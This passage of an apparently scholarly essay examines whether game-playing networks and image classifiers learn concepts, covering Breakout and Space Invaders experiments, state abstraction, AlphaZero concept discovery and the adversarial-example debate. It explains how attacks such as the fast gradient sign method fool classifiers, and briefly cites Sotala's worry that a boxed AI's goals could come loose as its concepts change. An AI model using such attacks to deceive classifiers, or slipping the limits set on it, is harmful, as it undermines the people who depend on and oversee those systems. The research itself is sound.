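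He also objects when critics say that a network lacks "real" or "genuine" learning, because they can tighten the meaning of such words whenever a system meets the old standard. One group of critics reserved "real" learning for agents that can demonstrate what they have learned from formal definitions, which would imply that children don't really learn to walk. This objection applies less to Marcus than to some other critics, because he names specific changes that an agent with the concept should be able to handle.

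These arguments don't justify crediting machines with as much as possible. Buckner recalls Morgan's Canon in an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. The canon is a rule from animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process where a lower one will do. It favours explaining the tunnel in Breakout in terms of deep notches and later points. Firestone and Buckner mostly warn against inferring too much from failures, but the rule also limits what we may infer from DQN's successes.

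### What an agent can learn from one fixed game

Buckner suggests that improving the environment, without changing the learner, may be enough to prevent reward exploits in both people and networks. A similar argument about training data is a more direct defence against the evidence from altered games.

In ordinary Breakout, the paddle slides left and right at a single height. Suppose one set of weights, θ₁, values screens by whether the paddle is under the spot where the ball will come down, at whatever height the paddle happens to be. Another set, θ₂, does so only by checking for a bar in one particular row of pixels. As long as the paddle never leaves that row, the two can agree completely:

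Q(s, a; θ₁) = Q(s, a; θ₂) for every training screen *s* and action *a*

If the paddle's height never changes during training, a network that has learned "paddle" and an otherwise identical one that has learned "paddle at this height" predict the same values on every training screen. Their targets also match, because the next screen always comes from the same game. The loss is therefore the same for both, and another thousand hours of play would not favor one concept over the other.

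The choice between them must then depend on something other than the data, and in a DQN the architecture plays a large part. The convolutional filters respond to a bar wherever it is, but the layer of 512 units that follows has separate weights for each position, and training never adjusted those weights for a paddle higher up the screen. So it would not be surprising if the network's value estimates were wrong when someone raised the paddle.

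Firestone describes something similar in image classifiers. If a picture combines the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, people see a cat, but many networks label it an elephant. In ordinary photographs, texture is often enough to get the label right. Geirhos and colleagues built a training set by redrawing each object in the style of another image, so that the cats had only their shape in common. Networks trained on it classified the mixed pictures by shape. Hermann and colleagues got networks to classify mostly by shape just by adding blur, colour distortion and similar noise to the training images. These results concern classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to varying the paddle's height during training.

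The failure comes from the combination of a narrow training set and a learner that doesn't assume objects stay the same when they move, so the argument goes too far if it is used to blame the data alone. A practised human player has also seen the paddle at only one height, but would probably adjust quickly to another because people bring different expectations to the game.

Lake's group and Botvinick's disagree partly over whether designers must build this assumption in or an agent can learn it from varied experience. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, treats this as an open empirical question. He favours starting with general-purpose mechanisms and letting the system learn about particular domains, but proposes building agents on both principles and comparing them. Experiments that vary the training games address part of this question, though an agent that copes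 with many paddle heights might have learned only to interpolate between them.

### Two readings of "incidental"

Calling a failure incidental could mean that this agent has the concept but the test hides it, as with the babies who drop their toys. It could also mean that this agent lacks the concept but the same method could learn it under better conditions. The classifiers that learned to use shape fit this second meaning, because the networks that succeeded had been trained differently from the ones that failed. Firestone says that the failing networks just hadn't used shape until their environment required it. That is true of the kind of network, but it doesn't show that the individual networks that had already learned to answer "elephant" were tracking cats.

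To show that a trained network has a hidden concept, researchers have to keep its weights fixed, change the test conditions, and get the missing behaviour. To show that the concept is learnable, they can train a new network from scratch. The claim that the concept is hidden contradicts what Marcus says about the Breakout agent, whereas the claim that it is learnable is compatible with all of that and contradicts only his wider pessimism about deep learning.

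The argument from narrow training supports only the second claim. If the data gave the agent no reason to separate the paddle from its height, that suggests it probably didn't. Botvinick and colleagues similarly defended the prospects of learning without claiming that DQN understood igloos. In his 2023 book, Buckner also avoids assuming that current models are intelligent or rational, and calls them at best "slivers of rational agents".

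### When the appeal to performance stops being testable

Nearly any failure can be blamed on some limit on performance. If a defender never names the limit, or names a new one each time an experimenter removes the last, no result could count against the claim that the system has the concept. The explanation is worth offering only if the defender names the limit responsible and predicts that the failure will disappear without it. Removing the limit also must not supply the missing ability, as a teacher would by giving a nervous pupil the exam answers.

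Firestone applies this discipline to a case that counts against the machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge simple drawings, including whether two shapes were the same. The networks easily learned whether shapes touched or enclosed one another, but stayed at or near chance on same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone argues that sharper eyesight doesn't explain the human advantage, that people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and that the drawings weren't tailored to people, since even ducklings manage similar tasks. He concludes that the difference for these architectures is probably a deep one, but allows that a more accommodating test could still show otherwise. It is also hard to blame a shortage of data when the networks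 had a million examples. Later work did find an architecture that could solve the task, though inefficiently.

The same dispute has since moved to large language models, which learn by predicting text. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that failing a test always shows a missing competence. They say a model can have an ability and still fail because the test makes unrelated demands, the model has too little computation, or another process inside the network interferes. Their best examples compare results from the same model. Hu and Frank asked language models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was the better sentence, and also checked which one the models gave the higher probability. The second method often made the models look more competent, which suggests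 that answering questions about grammar was an extra burden. In another case, a model filled a blank in a sentence about lamps incorrectly after a few internal steps of computation but correctly after more, with the same weights.

Interference is harder to demonstrate from behaviour. Networks trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, can form a general procedure while memorised answers still spoil their results on new sums. Researchers could tell this only by examining the network's internal workings. Something similar could happen in a DQN that had both a general way of tracking the ball and habits tied to familiar screens, but researchers would have to find both inside the network before attributing its misses to interference.

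It isn't always clear whether a demand is auxiliary. Webb and colleagues reported that language models do well at letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?". When the alphabet was shuffled, much as one might alter a game, the models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell, who ran this test, concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without a tool, and that counting isn't part of reasoning by analogy. Buckner warned that people can mean different things by "competence", so what looks like a factual disagreement may be partly about which ability matters.

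Millière and Rathkopf call a cause of failure auxiliary if it lies in parts of the system that don't explain its success. In the raised-paddle case, this criterion seems to count against the claim of a hidden concept. A DQN uses one mapping from screens to action values, and as far as one can tell from outside, the same mapping makes it miss when the paddle is raised and play well at the normal height.

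The claim could still be right if the earlier layers represent the paddle at any height and only the later layers, which turn that representation into joystick movements, are tied to the old height. An experimenter could freeze the earlier layers, retrain the rest briefly with the paddle raised, and compare how quickly the network recovers with how quickly one learns when its frozen layers were never trained on Breakout. A much faster recovery would be some evidence that the earlier layers already held something reusable, though it might be only a good edge detector. Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining a network's internals for the same reason, but caution that researchers can find a feature that contributes little to the network's behavior. The experimenter would therefore also have to change the feature and see whether the paddle moves accordingly.

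Their second charge, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is against people who dismiss a successful strategy merely because humans do it differently. Unlike anthropofabulation, it concerns the process rather than how well people perform. They argue that a network with a general procedure for addition is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas a giant table of memorised sums would not be enough.

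More recent writing mostly extends these arguments to language models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether we may excuse human errors as slips of performance while counting a model's errors against it, and suggests that if human competence is less perfect than linguists assume, the human errors should count too. Applied to Breakout, this means recording how often people miss after the paddle is moved, instead of assuming that anyone with the concept of a paddle would rarely miss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats that passing or failing one test does not prove whether a system has an ability.

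## The case that the systems learn concepts unlike human ones

Marcus and his critics mostly argue about whether DQNs have human concepts of a wall or a paddle. A network might lack both and still have concepts of its own. Kaj Sotala pointed towards this possibility in a 2015 essay, where he argued that concepts are "cognitive tools that are used for getting rewards". If so, a learner with different rewards has no particular reason to form the same concepts as we do.

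Suppose that an action in state s₁ earns a reward, and that in each of four other states, s₂ to s₅, some action leads to s₁. Sotala expects a learner to form a common concept for these four states, and to treat it as closer to its concept of s₁ than to its concept of a state many moves away. The four states share a concept because each is one move from s₁ and so has the same value, whether or not they look alike.

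He adds that people also form concepts for reasons other than reward. We seem to build models of our surroundings automatically, and curiosity leads us to concepts that summarise what we have already seen. A DQN learns only from the score, so its concepts should follow reward more closely than ours do.

### The map of Space Invaders

Sotala's evidence is the map of the network's internal states in DeepMind's *Nature* paper. Mnih and colleagues let a trained DQN play Space Invaders and, for each screen, recorded the activity of the 512 units just before the outputs. They reduced these records to two dimensions and coloured each point by the value the network gave the screen. Screens that look alike mostly lie close together, but so do some that look different but have similar values. Sotala also notes that some similar-looking screens with different values lie apart. He concludes that the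 agent has learned a primitive "concept space".

Near the end of a level, for example, the shields hardly affect how many points are still to come, and the network gives nearby representations to screens on which the shields look quite different, though a person would still see shields there.

The map is weaker evidence than it looks. The outputs are weighted sums of those 512 activities, so any network that estimates values well must have a last layer that makes the values easy to compute. Flattening 512 dimensions into two also distorts distances. Still, the layer seems to represent more than a screen's estimated value. The network gives high values both to full screens and to nearly cleared ones, since clearing a level brings a new set of invaders, but the two kinds of screen lie in different parts of the map.

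One of Sotala's readers called the network's concepts "surely alien", arguing that its world is really a set of coordinates and movement patterns, although a DQN actually receives pixels. The same reader bet that one could match the network's internal states to the player's position, the height of the enemies and the aim of a shot. Those are fairly familiar quantities, so if the reader is right about the match, the concepts would be less alien than the reader claimed.

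### What Q-learning allows a learner to ignore

The theory of state abstraction, a branch of reinforcement learning theory, makes Sotala's idea more precise. A *state abstraction* is a function φ that assigns each state to a group, and the learner treats all states in a group as the same. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the many existing proposals into one framework. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the loop of states, actions and rewards.) *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes each kind of abstraction as a rule about which pairs of states may share a group.

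Write Q\* for the Q-values under the best possible play. An abstraction is *Q\*-preserving* if it merges two states only when every action has the same optimal value in both:

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action *a*

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out a stricter condition for a *model-preserving* abstraction. Two states may share a group only if each action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each of the other groups. Any abstraction that meets this condition also preserves Q\*, as *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) notes, but an abstraction can preserve Q\* without meeting it.

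An invented game shows the difference. A player stands in a corridor and can step left or right. The discount factor is 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple. One screen has an apple worth 2 points to the left and a pit to the right. Another has a key to the left and a wolf to the right. The key is worth no points, but on the next move it opens a chest worth 4 points. Everything except the key ends the round.

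| | Apple screen | Key screen |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for stepping left | 2 | 0 |
| Best reward one move later | none | 4 |
| Q\*(left) | 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Q\*(right) | 0 | 0 |

The Q-values match, so a Q\*-preserving abstraction may merge the two screens. A player using the merged group steps left on both and never loses a point. But it can't tell from the group whether the screen showed an apple or a key, so it couldn't treat the two differently if keys became deadly. A model-preserving abstraction has to keep the screens apart, because stepping left earns 2 points on one and 0 on the other. Even this condition doesn't always separate screens that show different objects. If a pear worth 2 points replaced the apple, the apple and pear screens could share a group.

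Merging of this kind doesn't harm Q-learning. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that a Q-learner that sees only the groups of a Q\*-preserving abstraction still learns a policy that is optimal in the original game. But if an abstraction merges all states with the same best action, regardless of their values, Q-learning can settle on a poor policy.

Their example is a grid where each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Special actions change the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, or raise the counter, with a fixed penalty. An abstraction that preserves Q\* keeps the position and the colour and drops the counter. It keeps the colour only because the colour determines the penalty for an action that no good player takes. A Q-learner would lose nothing by ignoring the counter, even if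 the counter changed visibly throughout the game.

These results concern learners that store values in a table, but *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests how to extend the idea to deep networks. One can treat a network's internal features as the state abstraction, and the remaining layers as the part that estimates values from it. The theory then shows which distinctions the reward doesn't require the features to preserve. A DQN may still preserve them, because a network with more than a million weights can have room for distinctions it doesn't need.

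### When an agent has to learn how its world works

The merged corridor player can confuse apples and keys without penalty because only points count. An agent that must pursue many different goals can ignore much less. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this intuition in *General agents contain world models*.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that don't change. The agent sees the complete state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as part of its input. A goal may be a sequence, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

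Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent determine an approximate *world model*, by which they mean the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone who knows only how the agent chooses can estimate each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an optimal agent (δ = 0), the error bound is about 0.71 at depth 2, which is too large to be informative. It falls to 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. For rare transitions, the error can still be large compared with the transition's probability P, so an agent may do well without having learned about unlikely events.

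The method extracts the model by offering the agent either-or goals. As a simplified example, suppose we want to know how often a shot from a certain spot hits. We let the agent choose between "hit at most six times in ten" and "hit at least seven times in ten", and a competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. By moving the threshold, we can find where its choice flips and infer the hit rate. Richens and colleagues tried a version of their method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the transitions with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

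This theorem doesn't apply to a DQN, because a DQN has one goal and no input for giving it another. In the corridor it steps left on both screens, so we could never learn from its moves that one of them has a key. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals involve only the next state need not have learned anything about the transitions. That result doesn't cover a DQN either, since a DQN counts rewards many moves ahead. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a DQN contains a world model.

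The theorem is more relevant to the list of new goals for Frostbite. An agent that could pursue any such goal nearly optimally would come close to meeting the theorem's conditions, so we would have good reason to credit it with knowledge of how floes, fish and bears behave. The raised paddle in Breakout is different because it changes the environment and keeps the goal the same. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, an agent could be optimal for every goal without having learned which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. So an agent might do well on the Frostbite goals and still miss the ball when the paddle in Breakout is raised.

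A world model in this sense is a set of probabilities of getting from one state to another, not a set of human concepts. The proof doesn't show that the agent plans with these probabilities or divides its states into objects such as balls and walls. The original proof also didn't cover agents that see only part of the state, a case that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) examines.

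### Concepts from AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn

The best evidence that reward alone can produce unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. Its algorithm differs from DQN. A network suggests moves and rates positions, and a search explores possible continuations before each move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack.

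They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", something useful with the irrelevant parts stripped away, and represent it as a vector *v* in the space of a layer's activations. They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the knowledge behind the better move had probably arrived late in training. For each position they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior ones, and looked for the sparsest vector that satisfied

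v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations along the preferred and the inferior line. Roughly speaking, *v* measures something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.

Many vectors meet this condition without being worth calling concepts, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each one was *teachable*. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more after training on a concept's positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The group then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games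 did not account for them consistently better than human games did. "New" here means new relative to a sample of human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so some humans could already know a concept that passed.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

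| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. This is a small result with no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the players may have learned only to expect strange moves, though people at this level look for strange moves anyway.

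In one of the positions, White's queen and rooks are putting pressure on a weakened king, and most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers can describe the concept only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They think AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and has fewer fixed ideas about which plans suit which positions. The separate elements were mostly familiar, and one grandmaster called a plan useful but "not natural". These concepts therefore differ from human ones, but people, or at least world champions, can understand them.

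Much of this may not carry over to DQN. Schut and colleagues extracted plans from AlphaZero, which searches ahead, while DQN does not. AlphaZero also receives the board with each kind of piece already marked, so it never had to learn to identify pieces from pixels.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a related pattern in another kind of chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The drop in accuracy shows that the human concepts become harder to detect, but not that different concepts have replaced them, so the teaching test is more convincing evidence.

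### What the word "concept" adds

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that "concept" is just a generous name for a regularity. The objection has some merit, because any function groups together inputs that get the same output. Even a giant table that lists a value for each screen "merges" the screens with the same value. The word "concept" is worth using only if it leads us to expect something that "regularity" doesn't.

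Suppose an experimenter freezes the early layers of a network that plays the corridor game, adds a third button, and retrains the remaining layers to press it on apple screens but not on screens with other values. The retraining leaves out key screens. If the early layers represent apple and key screens as one kind of thing because they are worth the same, the network should also press the button for keys. If they represent only separate visual patterns, it should press for keys only to the extent that key screens look like apple screens. If they represent something like our concept of an apple, it should press for apples in new places and against new backgrounds, but not for keys.

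All of these results are compatible with the claim that the system learned a regularity. The claim that it learned a concept based on value can be tested, because it predicts a particular pattern of success and confusion. AlphaZero has passed roughly this kind of test, since lessons on some examples of a concept improved its play on others. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also reported that strengthening a concept's vector inside the network improved its play on matching puzzles. The map of Space Invaders does not provide such a test, because it shows only which screens lie close together. A possible parallel in image classifiers is *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label although people can't see them.

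### Stating goals in human terms

If a system's concepts follow its reward, people may have trouble telling it what they want. Someone might want the corridor player to fetch keys and leave apples alone, but its merged representation contains nothing that "key" could refer to. The designer of a toy game can fix this with more training because they know which objects matter. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem is general, and that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can sensibly try to give the systems human values.

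The mismatch between a system's concepts and human ones has been compared to sharing juice with a young child who thinks a taller glass always holds more. The adult and the child may both want a fair split and still disagree about what is fair. Using the same word can hide such a mismatch. For example, an image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves.

In the series *Concept Safety* (2019), Sotala worries that an AI's concepts may change after people have set its goals. He imagines an AI that has learned to stay in a box, with "in the box" understood in terms of classical physics. The AI then learns quantum mechanics, where location is no longer a basic notion. A human physicist who learns quantum mechanics still doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because the fall would be just as dangerous. Sotala hopes that an AI's goals could likewise stay attached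 to the concepts in which people first defined them, but he admits he has no rigorous account of how. A reader replied that the hard part would then be stating the right goal in terms of a poor early model of the world, and Sotala agreed that this was a key problem.

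## What adversarial examples show about image classifiers

The classifier that applied "wolf" to snow relied on something visible in the photographs, but classifiers can also rely on patterns that people can't see. People argued that such fragility shows a lack of concepts in classifiers before anyone applied the argument to game-playing agents. Classifiers are also a simpler test case than DQNs, because people supply the correct label for every training picture and can tell exactly when the network gets one wrong.

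Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choice. If *f* is the classifier, *x* the picture and *l* the wrong label, they looked for the smallest *r* such that

f(x + r) = l

with every pixel still in its legal range. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, and called the results *adversarial examples*. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

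The direction of a change matters much more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, including some with a different number of layers and some trained on entirely different images. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% in the tests on digits, but it was high enough that the errors were unlikely to come from a quirk of one network.

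Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that their results suggest classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts with nothing behind them, because it works well on naturally occurring pictures but fails on adversarial examples.

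### Why small changes add up

The same paper explains how a change too small to notice can have such a large effect. Consider a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If someone adds a small change η to the input *x*, the output becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose no single input may change by more than ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each input then pushes the output in the same direction, and the total change is

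ε × m × n

where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs.

A DQN's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each value changes by 0.005, with the changes all pushing the output in the same direction, the output moves by 0.005 × 0.01 × 28,224, or about 1.4. If the values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, a random pattern typically moves the output by only about 0.008, or 168 times less.

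A deep network isn't a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error *J*. The same calculation can give the effect of each pixel, written ∇ₓJ. The attacker needs only its sign:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights and *y* for the correct label. This is the *fast gradient sign method*, which takes a single step where the earlier method needed a long search. It turned a photograph of a panda into one that a network labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When the method made larger changes to handwritten digits, they were still readable, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

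*Adversarial training*, which adds such pictures to the training set with their correct labels, cut that error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size made almost no difference.

The linear explanation is incomplete, because later researchers found adversarial examples it doesn't account for, and classifiers that behave less linearly haven't proved more robust. It explains how an attack succeeds, but little about what the network has learned. Goodfellow and colleagues call criticizing deep networks for this vulnerability "somewhat misguided", because a deep network can in principle represent a function that resists these attacks, and ordinary training doesn't optimize for one. They think networks can learn robustness, but that doesn't mean the networks they attacked already had a hidden form of it.

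### Surface statistics and texture

Two other lines of work seemed to support the Potemkin charge without using adversarial attacks. In *Measuring the Tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017), Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio filtered some of the fine or coarse detail out of pictures while leaving the objects recognisable to people. Convolutional networks trained on one version of the pictures did up to 28 percentage points worse on others. Jo and Bengio concluded that the networks rely on superficial statistics of the training pictures instead of learning more abstract concepts.

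In the other line of research, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used images such as cats with elephant skin to show that many networks go by texture where people go by shape. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and another group described this and many similar failures as shortcuts.

Neither finding has turned out to be a fixed limit of neural networks. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported that a very large Google network went by shape in 87% of such conflicts, compared with about 96% for people. Jo and Bengio's observation has held up, but "superficial" now seems the wrong word for it. Later experiments showed that networks can learn to classify pictures correctly from fine detail alone, even when that detail looks meaningless to people. If fine detail does predict what is in a photograph, a network that uses it is not simply picking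 up a quirk of its training set.

### Training on labels that look wrong

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial attacks succeed largely because they alter patterns that actually predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a *feature* as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over all pictures *x* is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has altered every picture to lower y · f(x) as much as the permitted changes allow. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called a *non-robust feature*.

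For example, let dogs be +1 and cats −1. Suppose a faint pattern averages 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, and an invisible change to the image can shift it by 1. The pattern helps tell the animals apart, but an attacker can lower the dog average to 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which indicates a cat. Snout length might average 0.6 for dogs and shift by only 0.1, so it would still average 0.5 after an attack. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both features, because the classifier is scored only on whether its labels are right.

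Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and ships. The steps were:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training picture, say of a ship, start from some other picture chosen at random.
3. Adjust this second picture until it produces nearly the same activity in the network's last layer before the output as the ship did.
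4. Label the result "ship", and train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, with no attacks.

They also ran a control with an ordinary network in place of the robust one in steps 1 and 3, then tested all the networks on the original test photographs, with and without attacks. The attack sizes in the table are distances over all 3,072 colour values of a picture. An attacker who spread the larger one evenly would change each value by a little over 2 on its scale of 0 to 255.

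| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that ordinary training can produce a fairly robust classifier if the pictures contain the right features, so fragility depends partly on the data. In the last row, the rebuilt pictures tended to look like the ones the procedure had started from, and a person would have thought most of the labels were wrong. The new network still classified 87.7% of the real photographs correctly.

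In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues mislabelled the pictures deliberately, choosing the next class in the list as each picture's target. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it the target label, and then wrote that label into the training set. A person would see birds labelled "cat" and cats labelled "deer" throughout the new set. The researchers trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

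The new network labelled 43.7% of the test photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. If it had learned only what a person can see, it would have called a real cat a "deer", because every training image that looked like a cat had that label. It gave shifted labels like this to only 16.2% of the photographs. The faint changes that made the first network call a bird a "cat" must have resembled something in real photographs of cats, and the new network relied on this more than on the visible animals.

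They repeated the procedure, this time fooling a robust network. The new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of the photographs and the shifted label to 65.5%, as one would expect if it had learned from the visible animals. In another version, they chose the target labels at random, so the visible content carried almost no information about the label, and accuracy on real photographs rose to 63.3%.

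These results are a serious problem for the Potemkin charge. Merely superficial features should not help with new images, but the features behind these adversarial examples helped a new network classify photographs it had never encountered. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the distinction between robust and non-robust features is a human one. They argue that the training objective does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well.

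### Whether the features were in the photographs

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to challenge these experiments. Eric Wallace argued for a less surprising explanation, that the experiments indirectly copy one network's knowledge into another. The usual way to do this is *distillation*, in which a new network trains on an old one's outputs.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the adversarial changes weren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, until it got about 63% of the CIFAR-10 test set right, and had it label the training pictures. He then kept only the 18,768 unaltered pictures that it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels still got 49.7% of the test set right. In another experiment, he used a network that had learned to read digits to label pictures of clothing, so that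 a dress might become an "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels then read digits with 91% accuracy.

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept the findings but not the criticism. Their results hold when the old and new networks have different architectures, so the new network can't simply be recovering the old one's weights. It must be learning features from the old network, and useless features wouldn't help it with new photographs. They suggest that Wallace's first network may have associated green backgrounds with frogs. It would then mislabel a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network could learn from that mistake that green goes with "frog", which is often true.

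This reply seems right about usefulness. But Wallace's experiments show that good results after training on wrong labels are not, by themselves, evidence of *invisible* features, since a green background is visible. The evidence for invisible features has to come from the version with systematically shifted labels, where the robust features pointed to the wrong class. That version is also the best answer to Gabriel Goh, who calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version with random targets.

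Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a limit to this account: some adversarial changes fool a network without containing anything that a new network could usefully learn. He built adversarial examples that fooled one network while a group of ten others still classified them correctly. The standard attack fooled freshly trained networks 82.5% of the time, and his fooled them 1.7% of the time. When he repeated the experiment with the shifted labels, a new network trained on his examples gave the correct label to only 2.8% of real photographs, compared with 33.2% for one trained on standard examples.

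He also gave a simple example of fragility in which there were no faint features to explain it. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and one training label in ten wrong. A classifier could solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After one pass through the data, the network had learned a robust rule. But after it was trained until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels as well, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer for almost every test picture. The network seems to have learned the difference between black and white, with further training adding fragile exceptions to a good rule.

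Engstrom and colleagues agree that some adversarial examples are bugs and say they never meant to claim otherwise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for examples that come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. We therefore can't tell from a single adversarial example whether a network used an unfamiliar but useful feature or just made an error.

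### Features, noise and artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) proposes a third possibility besides useful features and errors. Some non-robust features might be *artefacts*, which the processing introduces but which still carry information. For example, a lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light was and how bright it was, but it isn't an object in the scene, and its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light.

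His stranger example comes from a forest in Germany where he used to cycle. Sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine, in which a jagged shape spread across his field of vision. During his stay, the shape perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

The test with shifted labels can't distinguish an artefact of this kind from a real feature. If convolutional networks tend to produce the same "flare" when they process pictures of cats, one network could learn it from another and use it to recognise new cats. Transfer between architectures makes this explanation less likely, but all the architectures in those experiments had a lot in common.

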